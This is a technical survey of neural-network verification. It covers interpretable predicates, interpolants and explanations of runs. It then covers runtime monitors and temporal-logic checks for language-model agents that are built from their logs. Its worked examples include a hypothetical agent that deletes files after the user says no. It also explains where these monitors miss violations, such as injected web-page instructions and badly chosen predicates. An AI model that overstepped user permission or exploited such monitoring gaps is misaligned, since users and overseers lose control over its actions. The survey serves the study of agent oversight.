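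The loss in performance was greater for a small language model trained on Shakespeare, which had to avoid repeating a common word twice in a row after any of about 26 million opening phrases. After ordinary training, the model failed on nearly 18 million of them. Training with the bound removed every failure, and the proof took less than 0.4 seconds, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 154 to 229. A third model, which Dathathri penalised for violations on randomly chosen phrases, also had no failures, and its perplexity was only 175. Checking it on every phrase took over 50 minutes, which seems worthwhile for a better model. With many more possible phrases, an exhaustive check would become impossible and only the bound would still work.

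## Predicates as explanations of decisions and of runs

A proof can show that a network meets a requirement without explaining why in terms people can follow. If an engineer asks why a controller never crashes, "the solver found no counterexample" is a correct answer, but it doesn't help the engineer predict what the controller will do in a new situation. The number-line proof does help, because "runs that start below 4 stay below 4" is both the proof and the reason. Other proofs can help in the same way if their statements mean something to people. Most attempts to find such statements concern single decisions, and a few concern whole runs.

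### Rules about which neurons are on

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) turns the on-off patterns of ReLUs into rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this answer". A rule usually constrains only some of the neurons, and the others can be on or off.

In a small example, a network with two inputs, a and b, chooses between class 1 and class 2. One neuron in its first layer computes max(a − b, 0) and the other computes max(a + b, 0). When the first neuron is on and the second is off, the score for class 1 is half of a − b and the score for class 2 is the negative of that, so the network always chooses class 1. In terms of the inputs, the rule is that if a is greater than b and a + b is at most 0, the answer is class 1.

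This translation is simple when a rule that mentions a neuron also mentions every neuron feeding into it, because the matching inputs then form a single region with flat sides. A rule about a deeper layer alone corresponds to many such regions, so it tends to cover more inputs but is harder to describe.

Gopinath and colleagues find rules in two ways. They can start from one input, record the complete on-off pattern of the neurons, and drop neurons from the pattern as long as a solver can still prove the rule. They can also run the network on a large dataset and train a decision tree to predict the answer from the neurons of one layer. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule for the solver to check. If the check fails, the tool fixes the on-off state of more neurons and tries again.

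A rule about a middle layer can also split a proof in two. To prove that every input in region A leads to output B, it is enough to prove that every input in A produces a certain pattern and that the pattern always leads to B. The first half needs only the layers up to the pattern, and the second half starts with the pattern's neurons already fixed. The second half can be reused in proofs about other regions.

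Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs. They used a decision tree to find a pattern in the fifth of six hidden layers that predicted the advisory "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 of the inputs. They then used the pattern on three regions where the network should give that advisory.

| Region | Direct proof | With patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, both aircraft fast | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
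| Intruder 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, any speeds | no result in 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Intruder over 55,947 feet away and slow | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the 7-minute proof has the simple two-part form. No single pattern covered either of the other two regions, so Gopinath and colleagues divided them up by the patterns of individual inputs and checked the parts in parallel. The table gives elapsed times for those regions, so the total computation may have been much greater.

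The 7-minute proof is a poor explanation, though. The solver could prove that the pattern leads to "clear of conflict" only after the tool had fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, which is too many for anyone to read as a reason.

To get readable rules, Gopinath and colleagues described them in terms of the inputs. They proved 3,600 rules about regions of inputs, taking about a minute for each, and fitted a box inside each region that gives a range for every variable. According to one box, the output is "clear of conflict" when the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, within certain angles and at certain speeds. In another rule, the distance and both angles are fixed, and the two speeds then make no difference. Experts on the system confirmed that this rule was valid and new to them. They also confirmed some of the boxes, although a few boxes came from patterns that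 the solver had failed to prove within 12 hours.

Each of these rules is easy to understand but covers a small part of the input space, so a list of 3,600 of them gives no overview of what the network does.

### Interpolants

In logic, if two statements A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only variables that occur in both A and B.

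On the number line, let A be "x is at most 3, and the next value x′ is x − 1", and let B be "x′ is at least 5". The statements "x′ is below 5", "x′ is below 4" and "x′ is at most 2" are all interpolants, because each follows from A, contradicts B and uses only x′, the one variable A and B share. "Below 4" is the most useful of the three for reasoning about runs, because it includes every start state and remains true after the next step. "Below 5" includes 4, where the network goes right, and "at most 2" leaves out the start state 3.

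In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray use interpolants to answer questions such as "What makes the cart go left?" about a network that balances a pole on a cart. Their method works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. For each layer, A describes all the values that would lead to "left", and B is a sample of values from states in which the network outputs "right". The interpolant covers everything in A and excludes the sample. The algorithm searches for a simple interpolant, because a simple condition is more likely to hold beyond the sampled states. That condition becomes the target for the previous layer.

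The final condition on the inputs is true whenever the network goes left, and perhaps in a few other states. Where it is false, the network always goes right. Conditions computed for both actions therefore guarantee each action in part of the state space and leave a narrow band undecided.

Each condition for the cart took less than five minutes to compute. The condition for "left" consists of two inequalities, at least one of which must hold. Each compares a constant with a weighted sum of four quantities: the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The angle has by far the largest weight in both. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that the network tends to push left when the angle is negative and right when the cart is left of centre, as they had expected. They then replaced the network with a controller that pushes left whenever the condition holds, and this controller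 matched the network's perfect score.

This is about as good as an explanation of a single decision gets, but the task is easy. Many simple linear rules can balance the pole, so a perfect score doesn't show that this rule closely matches the network. The method may not scale to much larger networks, because in tests on a toy problem its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, though only about linearly with the number of layers.

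The conditions can also replace the network in a proof. Dathathri and colleagues proved that if all four quantities are within 0.1 of zero, the pole's rotation speed is at most 0.5 one step later. The solver took 0.12 seconds because its formula contained the two conditions and the equations of motion but no neurons. In principle, the conditions could also replace the network in PPA's transition tests. The result would still be sound because each condition covers every state where the network picks the corresponding action, but it might include steps that the real system can't take.

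*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) adapts interpolants from logic to statistics, giving up the guarantee and learning them from data. McMillan reports that the resulting explanations are short and very precise. They rest on statistical assumptions that may not hold, so they can't replace a logical interpolant in a proof.

### A second network as a predicate

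Inequalities work for angles and speeds, but nobody can write "there is a stop sign ahead" as an inequality over pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore train a second network to detect stop signs and use its output as the predicate. The requirement becomes "if the detector outputs yes, the driving network must brake". The solver searches for an image on which the detector outputs yes and the driving network does not brake. Xie and colleagues needed only minor changes to the solver Marabou to handle a formula containing both networks.

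The proof can therefore be no more reliable than the detector, the network that defines "stop sign". If the detector misses signs covered in snow, the proof does not apply to them, and the car may drive past. If it classifies random noise as a stop sign, the solver may report violations that don't matter. The worst case is when both networks fail to recognize the same signs, because the proof can then succeed even though the car doesn't stop for them. To make shared mistakes less likely, Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply approved detectors.

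The experiments tested the idea on tiny networks for recognizing handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The traffic-sign classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, the detectors had three of 5, and the images measured 16 by 16 pixels. One requirement was that whenever the detector for a class gives a positive result, the classifier must output that class. The tool proved this for every traffic-sign classifier. For digits, it found a violation in every case but one, which timed out.

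The traffic-sign result is surprisingly good, since the requirement covers every possible image, including noise. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the low resolution. Another possible explanation is that some detectors rarely or never output "yes", since a detector that always output "no" would trivially satisfy the requirement. They don't report how accurate the detectors were, so the proofs are hard to interpret.

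A network can also represent the predicate "this looks like the training data". Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and usually does so badly when the input is unfamiliar. When they restricted a requirement about digits to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples they show look something like digits. Without the restriction, the counterexamples looked like random noise. Someone repairing the network can learn much more from a misread digit than from noise.

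### Explaining every decision in a run

A decision can also be explained by the inputs that forced it. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation of one decision as a set of inputs whose current values guarantee that the network chooses the same action, whatever values the other inputs take. The explanation is minimal if no input can be removed from the set without losing this guarantee.

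A decision can have several minimal explanations, which may differ in size and share no inputs. In one of their examples, a network has three inputs, all equal to 1. Fixing the first two guarantees the decision, and so does fixing only the third. Both explanations are minimal because removing any input from either one would remove the guarantee.

An explanation of a run lists inputs at each step that together force the whole sequence of actions. It can use the fact that each state limits what the next one can be. Suppose the number-line policy starts at 3 and goes left three times. Explaining each decision separately gives "x was 3", "x was 2" and "x was 1". But if x is 3 and the network goes left, x has to be 2 and then 1, so "x was 3 at the start" explains all three moves. On a longer line, combining the separate explanations for a run of 1,000 moves would give 1,000 entries, when one is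 enough.

Checking an explanation of k steps directly requires a formula with k copies of the network, as in bounded model checking. Bassan and colleagues avoid this by working through the steps in order. They start with every input fixed at every step, then go through the first step's inputs one at a time, freeing each one if the first action still cannot change. The later inputs are still fixed, so the later actions can't change either. At the second step, only the second action needs checking, because the inputs left fixed at the first step already guarantee the first action. Each formula therefore needs only one copy of the network.

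This gives a minimal explanation, but not necessarily the smallest. To find the smallest, the method collects sets of inputs that could change at least one action if altered. Every valid explanation must include at least one input from each set, since otherwise altering the whole set could change the run. The smallest explanation is therefore the smallest collection of inputs that includes at least one from each set.

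The experiments used two kinds of policy. The GridWorld policy has eight inputs and moves an agent on a 10-by-10 grid. The TurtleBot policy controls the small robot with distance sensors, here with nine inputs. All the networks had two hidden layers, with 8 neurons per layer for GridWorld and 32 for TurtleBot. Runs had up to 14 steps for GridWorld and up to 8 for TurtleBot. The table gives the average number of inputs in an explanation and the average time. Each method finished on at least 91% of the runs.

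| Method | GridWorld inputs | GridWorld seconds | TurtleBot inputs | TurtleBot seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the smallest one-step explanations | 35 | 4 | 17 | 77 |
| Free inputs using k copies of the network | 33 | 304 | 6 | 1,084 |
| Free inputs one step at a time | 18 | 1 | 6 | 764 |
| Find the smallest explanation | 7 | 39 | 5 | 267 |

Joined explanations were about five times too large in GridWorld and more than three times too large for TurtleBot, even though each part was as small as possible for its own step. The TurtleBot explanations were too large because joining them can count the same sensor reading many times. In these runs the robot only turns on the spot, except perhaps at the last step, and each turn shifts the readings by one position, so six of the seven distance readings after a turn are copies of earlier ones.

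The GridWorld results also show that a minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. Freeing inputs with k copies and freeing them one step at a time both give minimal explanations, but these averaged 33 and 18 inputs respectively, while the smallest explanations averaged 7. Which minimal explanation the tool finds depends on the order in which it tries the inputs. In one run of eight steps, the smallest explanation had five inputs, which together forced all eight moves. They were part of the agent's location information at the first step and one sensor at the sixth.

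Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each input influences an output. They took the inputs each method ranked highest, as many as the smallest explanation contained, and checked whether fixing them would force the actions. For runs of a single step, between 2% and 23% of these sets did. For longer runs, the rate never exceeded about 2%. The test is harsh, because neither method is designed to find inputs that force an action, and a set of the smallest possible size fails if it includes even one unnecessary input. Still, it shows that the inputs they rank highest don't reliably determine what the policy does.

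Each of these explanations covers a single run. It identifies the inputs that forced the actions, which is useful after an accident, but it can't explain why no accident ever happens.

### Comparing neurons on the states a policy reaches

Model checking can also support explanations that are not proofs, by selecting the states to study. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) build the chain of states that a policy can reach, as they do in their work on policies that choose actions at random. They use the model checker Storm to find the states relevant to a property, run the network on each of these states, and calculate how strongly every pair of neurons is correlated. This produces a co-activation graph, whose nodes are neurons and whose links are weighted by the correlations. Standard algorithms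 then rank the neurons and divide them into communities of strongly correlated neurons.

The main example is a taxi that has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. The policy always completes its first two jobs. The first job has 12 relevant states, and the first two together have 206, because the second passenger can appear in several places. The communities in the two graphs overlap by about 97%, which suggests that the network uses mostly the same parts for both.

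The rankings differ more. For two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When Gross and Spieker cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, the same as if the taxi chose among four destinations at random. For one job, the highest-ranked inputs were the fuel level, one coordinate of the destination and the number of jobs completed, and cutting them reduced the probability to 0.

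These checks support the rankings only weakly, because Gross and Spieker don't report what happens after cutting low-ranked inputs, and removing almost any input might do similar damage. The ranking for the first job also places the number of jobs completed among the top three inputs, even though that number stays at 0 until the job ends and so can't help the network distinguish between states before then. A correlation means that two neurons vary together over the chosen states, and with only 12 states this can easily happen without either neuron affecting the decision.

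### The groups of states as an explanation

An invariant is a statement that is true in every start state and remains true after every step, so it is true throughout every run. For example, "x is below 4" is an invariant of the number-line policy. Every successful PPA proof produces an invariant, because a run never leaves the groups that the tool has reached. The certificates that reduce a multi-step question to a one-step question are also invariants.

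The number-line invariant is a good explanation because anyone can check it and it covers every run, whereas an explanation in Bassan and colleagues' sense covers only one run. It also shows that starting at 4, or slipping from 3 to 4 as in the slippery version, would break it.

The invariant can be simpler than the predicates a tool used to find it. The refinement loop found two predicates for the number line, but the proof doesn't need "x is at least 5". The predicate "x is below 4" alone puts 0 to 3 in one group and 4 to 6 in another. The second group mixes safe and unsafe states, so it counts as unsafe, but no abstract run reaches it.

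This suggests a way to simplify a finished proof, much as Bassan and colleagues free inputs one at a time. The tool could remove one predicate at a time, check whether the proof still works, and restore the predicate if it doesn't. The remaining predicates would all be necessary, although a different order of removal might leave fewer. Each attempt would need a new proof over larger groups, which take longer to test, so the method would be practical only for proofs that are already fast.

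### When a correct rule explains little

Real proofs are rarely as readable as the number-line proof. Refinement can produce dozens of thresholds, many of them accidental. Someone who reads "block 3 is at position 5 or higher" in such a list cannot tell whether the 5 matters.

Removing unnecessary predicates or searching for simple interpolants would help with accidental thresholds. Neither can help if the policy's safety depends on many separate cases. This may be true of Blocksworld, where the proofs with hand-chosen predicates were in effect exhaustive. The TurtleBot proofs of Jain and colleagues are more encouraging, because a small set of predicates seems to have been enough at every distance from the obstacle. So far, the complexity of the explanation seems to depend more on the task and the policy than on the verification method.

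A rule can also be true without describing how the network works. PPA uses only the action the policy picks in each state, so two networks that always pick the same actions have the same abstract state graph. The number-line network compares x with 3.5. A larger network could store a separate action for each of the seven values of x and produce the same graph. If someone extended the line to 10, the first network would still go right at 8, but the second might not.

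This doesn't matter for a safety proof, which covers every state in the model however the network computes its choice, but it does matter to anyone who wants to predict behaviour outside the model or repair the network by changing its weights. Rules about neurons come closer to the mechanism, but a pattern that guarantees an output doesn't show what the neurons represent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine how researchers get from observations inside a network to claims about its mechanism, and propose five principles for making such inferences more rigorous. They find that neuroscientists face similar difficulties with brains. It seems best to treat a proved rule as one very reliable observation that a claim about the mechanism would have to fit.

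Predicates are hardest to interpret when the inputs are images, because a box for a handwritten digit gives a separate range for each of 784 pixels. Gopinath and colleagues make these boxes easier to judge by drawing the images with every pixel at its lowest or highest allowed value. They also found that rules about a middle layer grouped images of the same digit in different handwriting, so such rules may reflect features that a person would recognise, though the person still has to guess the feature from the pictures.

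Detector networks give predicates names, such as "stop sign", but Xie and colleagues use these predicates only for single decisions. To prove something about a drive, a tool would need a model of how the camera image changes as the car moves. Each detector would also add its neurons to every transition test, the same problem that ruled out "the network picks this action" as a predicate.

This work largely doesn't test whether any of these explanations helps people. Gopinath and colleagues, Dathathri and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, Bassan and colleagues, and Gross and Spieker report no user studies. The closest evidence comes from ACAS Xu experts, who confirmed that certain rules were valid, but this doesn't show that the experts could predict the network's advisories any better afterwards. A direct test would give one group the invariant and another a set of example runs, then ask both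 what the policy will do in states they haven't seen.

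## Language-model agents checked through models of their logs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The model takes a text describing the task and outputs a request to use a tool, for example to search a folder or delete a file. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An agent is therefore a policy. The order of its actions matters because, for example, deleting a file may be a serious mistake if the user hasn't agreed to it yet. The methods that prove small networks safe don't work on language models, so researchers record what agents do and analyse the records instead.

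### Why the proofs do not carry over

One obstacle is the size of language models. The largest networks proved safe with PPA have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or several thousand weights. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, test agents on seven language models, one with 397 billion parameters, tens of millions of times as many. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, considers exhaustive verification computationally infeasible at the scale of modern language models.

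The type of network also makes language models hard to check. Large language models are generally transformers, which use a step called attention to weight each earlier part of the text. Attention gives each part a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. For two parts with scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), so scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. A ReLU network becomes linear once a solver fixes which neurons are on, but softmax is curved everywhere, so no such choice makes it linear. Marzari and colleagues report that existing abstractions struggle to scale to transformers, and call this an open direction. The one transformer entry in their table of tools is a method for checking the robustness of single decisions, which they mark as not ready for reinforcement-learning policies.

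An agent's input also has no fixed form. On the number line, "x is at least 5" always refers to the same input, but an agent's text grows with every step, and the user's permission may appear in the second message of one run and the fortieth of another.

Finally, PPA needs a guard and an update for every outcome of every action. Nobody can write these for the whole web or for everything a user might say.

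The lack of an environment model seems to be a more basic problem than attention. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks language models exactly in small worlds with known rules. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 cells and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Their tool builds the chain of reachable states as Gross and Spieker did for ordinary networks, except that it describes each state in a prompt and reads the action from the model's reply.

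This tool only runs the language model, so its attention layers cause no difficulty. But it needs a formal model of the environment with few enough states to list, and the language model is given only the current state, not the history. Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The result applies only to one combination of model, prompt wording and reply parser. The language models they tested generally did worse than small networks trained for the same tasks.

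### From a log to a Markov chain

When the agent's environment has no formal specification, researchers usually start from recorded runs. They choose predicates about the agent's actions and surroundings, such as "a file has been deleted" or "the user has given permission". Each moment in a log then becomes a list of truth values, called an abstract state, and each run becomes a sequence of these states. Counting how often one state follows another gives a Markov chain. If the agent left state A 50 times and went to state B 10 of those times, the step from A to B has a probability of 0.2 in the chain. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate how likely a run is to violate a temporal property.

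The choice of predicates determines which violations the chain can show. Suppose the rule is "never delete a file before the user has confirmed it", and the logs contain 100 runs. In each run, the agent proposes to delete a file, the user says yes or no, and the agent lists the folder, then either deletes a file or stops.

| User's reply | What the agent does | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | deletes that file | 75 |
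| Yes | deletes a different file | 5 |
| No | stops | 18 |
| No | deletes the file anyway | 2 |

Seven runs break the rule, but different predicates give different estimates:

- With only "a file has been deleted", the chain shows that 82% of runs end in a deletion. It can't separate the permitted deletions from the others.
- Adding "the user has said yes" gives a violation rate of 2%, because deleting the wrong file after a yes looks correct.
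- Replacing that predicate with "the user has said yes to every deleted file" gives the right answer, 7%.
- If the predicates describe only the latest event, all 100 runs pass through the same "folder listed" state, and 82 of them go on to a deletion. The chain therefore estimates that 0.2 × 0.82, or about 16%, of runs contain a refusal followed by a deletion. Only 2% do.

In PPA, badly chosen predicates make a proof fail. Here they make the estimate wrong, and it can be too low or too high.

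### Warning an agent before it breaks a rule

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called *Pro2Guard* (2025), uses a learned chain to predict violations while an agent is running. The main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". In the logs, 31 of the 184 steps from "in the kitchen with the stove off" led to the stove being on, so that transition has a probability of about 0.17.

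For each abstract state, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that a run from that state stays safe. If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current abstract state and the risky step.

These three predicates don't record how long the robot has been away. A robot that has been away for one minute is in the same abstract state as one that has been away for nine, so the chain gives both the same risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues handle deadlines better in their tests on self-driving cars by adding a countdown to the state. For example, when the light turns green and the road is clear, the car has 100 steps of a tenth of a second to start moving, and the state records how many remain.

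They tested the household version on simulated tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the robot | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the robot | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the robot | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
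| Stop the robot | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at random would remove equal shares of the unsafe and completed runs. Stopping the robot at a threshold of 0.9, the strictest setting, did only slightly better, removing 94% of the unsafe runs and 82% of the completed ones. At 0.5, it removed 47% of the unsafe runs and 31% of the completed ones. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so every run was apparently one or the other, and the strictest setting seems to have stopped about four in five runs that would have ended well.

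Adding a warning worked much better, cutting unsafe runs by 65%, but it also cut completed runs by 20%. The warning also reminds the model of the rule. The researchers don't report a test in which the model simply receives the rule at the start, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the chain's predictions.

The driving tests use Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten code. Apollo contains no language model, but the monitor works the same way. The researchers measured the average warning time in seven scenarios that ended in a violation, and the rate of false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios.

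| Threshold | False alarms | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s |

The monitor warned before every violation, but its longest warning times mean little. At a threshold of 0.7, it raised a false alarm on every safe run, and a monitor that always raised an alarm at the start would warn even earlier. Only the threshold of 0.3 looks usable. At that setting, the monitor raises an alarm only when the probability of a violation, calculated from the chain, exceeds 70%, and in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

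The monitor needs little computation. With the probabilities computed in advance, each household decision took less than 50 milliseconds for a chain of 32 abstract states. The language model's size doesn't affect this time, because the monitor doesn't use the model's internals.

### How much a chain from 30 runs can tell

If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, the probability that 30 logged runs contain no violation is 0.99^30, or about 74%. To avoid treating everything absent from the logs as impossible, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add 1 to the count of every step that their knowledge of the domain doesn't rule out. Suppose the agent has left a state 30 times, three next states are possible, and one of them, an unsafe state, never occurred. The chain gives the unsafe state a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, but that number comes from the added 1, not from evidence about the agent.

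The researchers calculate how many runs they would need to be 95% confident that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs, but only for a weaker guarantee that treats steps absent from the logs as impossible.

The stronger guarantee is impractical for driving because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, so the result depends on very small probabilities. If a car has a 0.00005 chance of arriving safely at each step and the same chance of crashing, its risk of ever crashing is 0.5. If the chances are really 0.00004 for arriving and 0.00006 for crashing, the risk is 0.6.

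An error of 0.1 is also far too large for a rule that an agent should almost never break. More logs would not correct errors caused by a bad choice of predicates. In the deletion example, a chain that tracks only the latest event would still give an estimate of 16% after a million runs with the same proportions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

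The most important difference from PPA is that a chain learned from logs is not an over-approximation. On the number line, a solver finds the step from 4 to 6 even though no run from a start state reaches 4. Since 4 never appears in logs of those runs, a chain learned from them lacks the step. The PPA model therefore shows that starting the system at 4 would be unsafe, but the chain has no information about it.

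A clean result from a chain is therefore an estimate of how the agent behaves in situations like those in the logs. Like the sampling guarantees for recurrent networks, it can fail if the inputs change, for instance when a web page contains an attacker's instructions. It can also fail if the developer switches to a newer model. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, but the chain describes runs without warnings.

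### Learning the predicates from logs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues needed about 200 lines of code to define the household abstraction by hand. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani also relied on developers to define the states. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) try to automate this step with a decision tree. The tree tests predicates such as "the tests have passed" or "the agent has written more than 0 files", and each path through it ends in an abstract state.

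The tool chooses the predicates that best predict the agent's next action. Suppose an agent commits its code in half of the logged situations and runs its tests in the other half, so the uncertainty about its next action is one bit. If it always commits when the tests have passed and never otherwise, the predicate "the tests have passed" removes all of that uncertainty, and the tool adds the predicate to the tree.

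This criterion can leave out predicates that matter for safety. If an agent deletes files just as often after the user says no as after the user says yes, then "the user has said yes" doesn't help predict the agent's next action, and the criterion gives no reason to include it in the tree. But without that predicate, the tree can't show that the agent ignores the user's answer. A developer can define failure separately, but only in terms of variables that the tool records.

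Koohestani and colleagues also plan a refinement loop modelled on CEGAR, though their prototype doesn't include it yet. In ordinary CEGAR, a counterexample is spurious only if no possible run matches it. The planned loop would treat a counterexample as spurious if the counterexample contains a step that no logged run supports, so it could dismiss a rare but real violation. They state that the model over-approximates only the logged runs, so a property that holds in the model holds for those runs but may not hold for others.

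The evidence so far is limited. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal runs from random file operations and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual balance of reading and writing. The tool detected both kinds of anomaly but raised many false alarms about the balance of reading and writing. The researchers don't give the rates.

### Checking the runs themselves

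No chain is needed just to check whether the logged runs obeyed a rule. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what agents must do, and a version for finite runs suits plans that end. Elkoussy and Perez apply such rules directly to lists of tool calls, for example "every search is eventually followed by a citation".

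Their rules can also refer to particular files or other values in a run. Checking the rule "For every file, no deletion comes before a confirmation of that file" would find exactly the seven violations in the deletion example, without assuming that the agent's behaviour forms a Markov chain. Unlike a Markov chain, the check does not predict future runs.

Elkoussy and Perez tested the seven models on 12 types of task that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model in each setting. A run's score is the share of the rules it satisfies, weighted by importance. Every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of calls. This may be partly because Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules from one reference run per task, so a different order that also works could lose points. The tasks are artificial, with tools called "tool_a" and "tool_b" that perform simple arithmetic. A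 run can also score high despite a serious mistake, because one forbidden deletion may lower the score only slightly when there are dozens of other rules.

The program can also use these rules to block a tool call before it runs, if they are safety properties. A deletion without confirmation is already a violation when the agent requests it, whereas a missing citation becomes one only when the run ends. In one setting, the program blocked a forbidden call and gave a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst of the three settings for four models. In the household robot results, warnings also preserved far more completed tasks than stopping did.

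A program that blocked every unconfirmed deletion would enforce the rule whatever the language model did. This is probably the closest that current agents come to a safety proof, and it requires no analysis of the network. But the guarantee holds only if every deletion goes through the program and the program recognises confirmations correctly. Some predicates depend on facts outside the list of calls, so *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) lets rules query a tool's current state as well as the order of calls.

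Other predicates come from detectors that make mistakes, such as a program that looks for personal data in a message. Suppose a message goes out only if two detectors find nothing, and each misses 5% of the messages that contain personal data. Both miss 0.25% of those messages if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they miss the same ones. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the mistakes are correlated. The bound here would be 5%, provided the detectors' error rates are correct for the messages the agent actually sends.
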